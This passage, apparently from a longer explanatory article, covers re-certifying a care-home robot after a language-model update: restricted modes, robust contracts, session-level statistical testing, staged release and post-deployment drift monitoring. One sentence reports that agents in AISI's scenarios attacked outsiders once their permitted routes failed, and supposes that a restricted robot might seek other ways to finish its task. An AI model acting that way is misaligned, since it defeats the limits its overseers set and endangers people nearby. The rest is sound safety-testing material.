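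If the old model is no longer available, the home can restrict the new one. The operational layer in Bensalem and colleagues' design can already limit the robot's level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may act before a checkpoint. For example, a caregiver could approve every plan, the home could keep the arm switched off, and the robot could stop for a check after each room. The strictest choice is a minimal risk condition, a safe state prepared in advance, such as parking the robot at its charging station.

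Ordinary code should enforce these limits, because an instruction to the model would rely on the component that nobody has tested yet. The limits also make the robot's work easier. In the earlier example, the operational layer failed on 1% of easy plans and 20% of hard ones. If the robot makes only single visits along well-lit corridors, the layer's failure rate should be near 1%, provided that the new model's easy plans are no harder to judge than the old model's.

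That condition needs its own small test. With 59 clean sessions in restricted mode, the home could claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such sessions are safe. The test is needed because a restriction can provoke new behaviour. In AISI's scenarios, agents attacked outsiders after the permitted routes had failed. A robot that has lost its delivery tool might similarly look for another way to bring the water.

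### Contracts that weaken gradually

Bensalem and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy for the period before re-certification, which they call robust contracts. Under an ordinary contract, a layer guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, however slightly. Under a robust contract, a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee at most in proportion:

loss of guarantee ≤ K × violation of assumption, for violations up to a stated tolerance.

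Braking shows how this could work. Suppose the functional layer assumes a speed of at most 0.5 metres per second and guarantees that the robot stops 30 centimetres from a person. With a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the braking distance is v²/2, or 12.5 centimetres at the speed limit. At 0.55 metres per second it is 15.1 centimetres, so the robot stops 2.6 centimetres closer to the person than guaranteed. For speeds up to 0.6 metres per second, each extra centimetre per second reduces the clearance by at most 0.6 centimetres. An ordinary contract would guarantee nothing above 0.5 metres per second, while the robust one still guarantees 27 centimetres at 0.55.

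The proposal requires measuring how far an input is from meeting the assumption, but plans lack the obvious units that speeds and distances have. "Visit Room 12 but not Room 15" differs by one word from "Visit Room 12 and not Room 15", which means the same. It differs by two words from "Visit Room 12 and Room 15", which could send the robot into the middle of a clinical procedure. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined a suitable distance for the meanings that language models handle. Existing methods can certify that a model tolerates small changes to its input text, which is a different property.

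There is also no software yet that can determine from observed violations how far to relax an assumption, and no theory of how to update the contracts and the combined bounds as the assumptions change.

Even with a good measure of distance, some guarantees can't weaken gradually. The robot either enters a bathroom with its cameras on or doesn't. Physical systems have thresholds too. For example, a slightly overloaded arm may work normally until the robot tips over. The tolerance would have to end before any such threshold, so someone would have to know where the thresholds are.

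Bensalem and colleagues present robust contracts as a way to limit the damage before re-certification and agree that the rates must be established again if the change persists.

### Whole sessions as independent trials

The fourth step, running fresh sessions, has to address an objection that Bensalem and colleagues regard as fundamental: the steps in an agent's trace are not independent observations. Existing methods for dependent data each solve part of the problem, but none has been extended to several layers and traces of varying length.

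As with the simple test for clean runs, the home can avoid the problem by counting each whole session as one trial. The tester draws each instruction independently from the population that the certificate will cover, returns the robot and its surroundings to the same starting state, and records a single yes or no for each guarantee at the end. However, a long session then provides no more evidence than a short one.

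Three common situations break the independence of sessions:

- The robot keeps a memory. If it notes in one session that Room 15 may be ignored during rest hours, the same error can return in the next fifty. The tester can restore the memory before every session, but the certificate then covers only a robot with that memory. To cover a robot that learns over time, the tester would need many separate histories, each counted as one trial.
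- Sessions share a cause of failure. Fifty sessions on the same day have the same lighting, the same staff and the same misplaced furniture.
- The users change. Caregivers learn how to phrase instructions for the new model, so the sessions in the first week may not represent those in the tenth. The trials may still be independent, but the result describes the average over the test period.

The effect of shared causes can be large. When sessions come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation r, statisticians divide the number of sessions by

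1 + (m − 1) × r.

With 50 sessions a day and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so 1,000 sessions provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. It helps to spread the test over more days and to choose the day, room and caregiver at random for each session.

The home can run the first sessions without moving the robot, by replaying recorded instructions and having people check which of the new model's bad plans the user layer approves. If the layer approved bad plans in 60 of the first 200 replays, at most about 75% of sessions could be safe, at 95% confidence. The home could then reject the model before moving the robot.

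### The price of three separate bounds

Suppose the home runs 1,000 fresh sessions that meet these conditions. The user layer's guarantee holds in 940 of them. The operational guarantee also holds in 865 of those 940, and the functional guarantee holds in 822 of those 865.

The direct method ignores the layers and counts the 822 safe sessions out of 1,000. The 95% lower bound L is the success rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only 5%:

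sum over k from 822 to 1,000 of C(1000, k) × L^k × (1 − L)^(1000 − k) = 0.05.

The solution is L = 80.1%, just above the target. Meeting the target required at least 822 safe sessions.

The layer-wise method computes a bound for each of the three factors of B4 and multiplies the bounds. The result is only guaranteed if all three bounds are correct, so the tester divides the 5% error probability equally among them, giving each 1.67%.

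| | Sessions | Successes | Observed rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User layer | 1,000 | 940 | 94.0% | 92.2% |
| Operational layer, given the first | 940 | 865 | 92.0% | 89.9% |
| Functional layer, given both | 865 | 822 | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| Product of the three | | | 82.2% | 77.3% |
| All three, counted directly | 1,000 | 822 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

The same sessions therefore meet the target when counted directly but miss it by almost three points under the layer-wise method. The estimate is 82.2% either way, but multiplying the bounds amounts to assuming that the tester was unlucky in all three layers at once, which is much less likely than bad luck in one. At the same success rates, the layer-wise method would need about 5,000 sessions to raise its bound to 80.1%. Bensalem and colleagues list this widening of the gap between estimate and bound among the obstacles to certification.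 Direct counting avoids it and also handles failures that the layers share, because each session counts once however many layers failed in it.

Splitting by layer can save tests only if the home can keep one of the factors. Suppose the supplier had changed the motion controller instead of the language model, and the robot never replans. The first two factors would remain valid. If the home knew their product to be exactly 86.5%, it could test the new controller on 340 sessions in which the first two guarantees held. With 17 failures, the lower bound for the functional layer would be 92.6%, and

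0.865 × 0.926 = 80.1%.

That is about a third of the original work. But if the 86.5% came from 10,000 old sessions, the home would have to allow for error in that figure too, and the new test would need more than 800 sessions. The saving is substantial only when the old factors are known very precisely or follow from a proof.

After a change of language model the home can rarely keep any factor, so the layer-wise bound has no advantage. The separate counts are still worth recording because they show where sessions went wrong. Of the 178 unsafe sessions, 60 failed first at the user layer, 75 at the operational layer and 43 at the functional layer. The old model's corrected rates imply 50, 80 and 44. The increase at the user layer is about what chance would produce if the old figures also came from 1,000 sessions. If that count had risen from 50 to 120, the engineers would have known to start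 with the plan checker.

The home should also plan for an unlucky test result. A new model exactly as good as the old one, with 82.6% safe sessions, would still have about a 35% chance of missing the target in a test of 1,000 sessions. Reducing that chance to 20% takes about 1,450 sessions, or 29 days instead of 20 at 50 sessions a day. Old records could reduce the number of sessions needed only if the home could justify strong confidence in the update. A second attempt after a failed test has to come out of the same error budget.

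### Release, rollback and monitoring

A model that passes should still take over gradually. Wang and colleagues suggest a period in which the new version runs in the background or handles a small share of the work, with a response prepared for each kind of bad result. The responses are to stop further changes, restore the previous version, narrow the conditions of use or call in a person. Running the new model in the background can test only the robot's plans, so the home would have to give it some real instructions, for example one in ten.

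After the release, the home has to find out whether the certified rate still holds. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a monitor that ignores harmless changes. It raises an alarm when

lower limit on the current failure rate > upper limit on the original failure rate + tolerance.

The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, so the home can check it after every session. If the failure rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of the monitor ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. The method still works if the inputs drift, but it then tracks the average failure rate so far.

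In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that consistently harmed the classifier, although to a person it was arguably the mildest. An alarm that responded to every visible change would have been a false alarm for most of the distortions.

With 178 failures in 1,000 sessions, the upper limit on the robot's failure rate is 20.3% at 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of five points, the monitor would not raise an alarm until the lower limit passed 25.3%, even though the home had promised at most 20%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed threshold, and the natural choice for a certificate is the certified limit.

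After a long good record, the average responds slowly to a rise in failures. If the failure rate jumped to 30% on the first day, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm level would typically detect it after about 200 sessions. If the jump came after 5,000 good sessions, detection would take about 2,400 sessions from the jump. The remedy is to start a new test at every session and raise the alarm when any test does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least one divided by each test's false-alarm level, so a level of 0.01% gives at least 10,000 sessions.

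The monitor also relies on people to identify which sessions were unsafe. Suppose caregivers review five randomly chosen sessions a day. The next table shows the typical delay with a threshold of 20%, using the evenly spread bets described earlier.

| Failure rate after the change | Reviewed sessions until the alarm | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,740 | 348 |
| 30% | 430 | 86 |
| 50% | 49 | 10 |

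*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows. The delay of almost a year for a small decline is too long to protect anyone, particularly if the supplier releases a new model every few months. To shorten the delay, the home can review more sessions or count events that sensors record automatically, such as collisions.

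This is why the home also needs the daily equality test, which requires no labels and can detect a replaced model within days, long before enough unsafe sessions have accumulated. Using both tests also helps to explain an alarm. If the failure rate has risen and the model's answers have changed, it is sensible to try restoring the old model first. If the answers have not changed, the cause is more likely to be in the home, such as new residents, a failing sensor or a different daily routine, and restoring the old model would probably not help.
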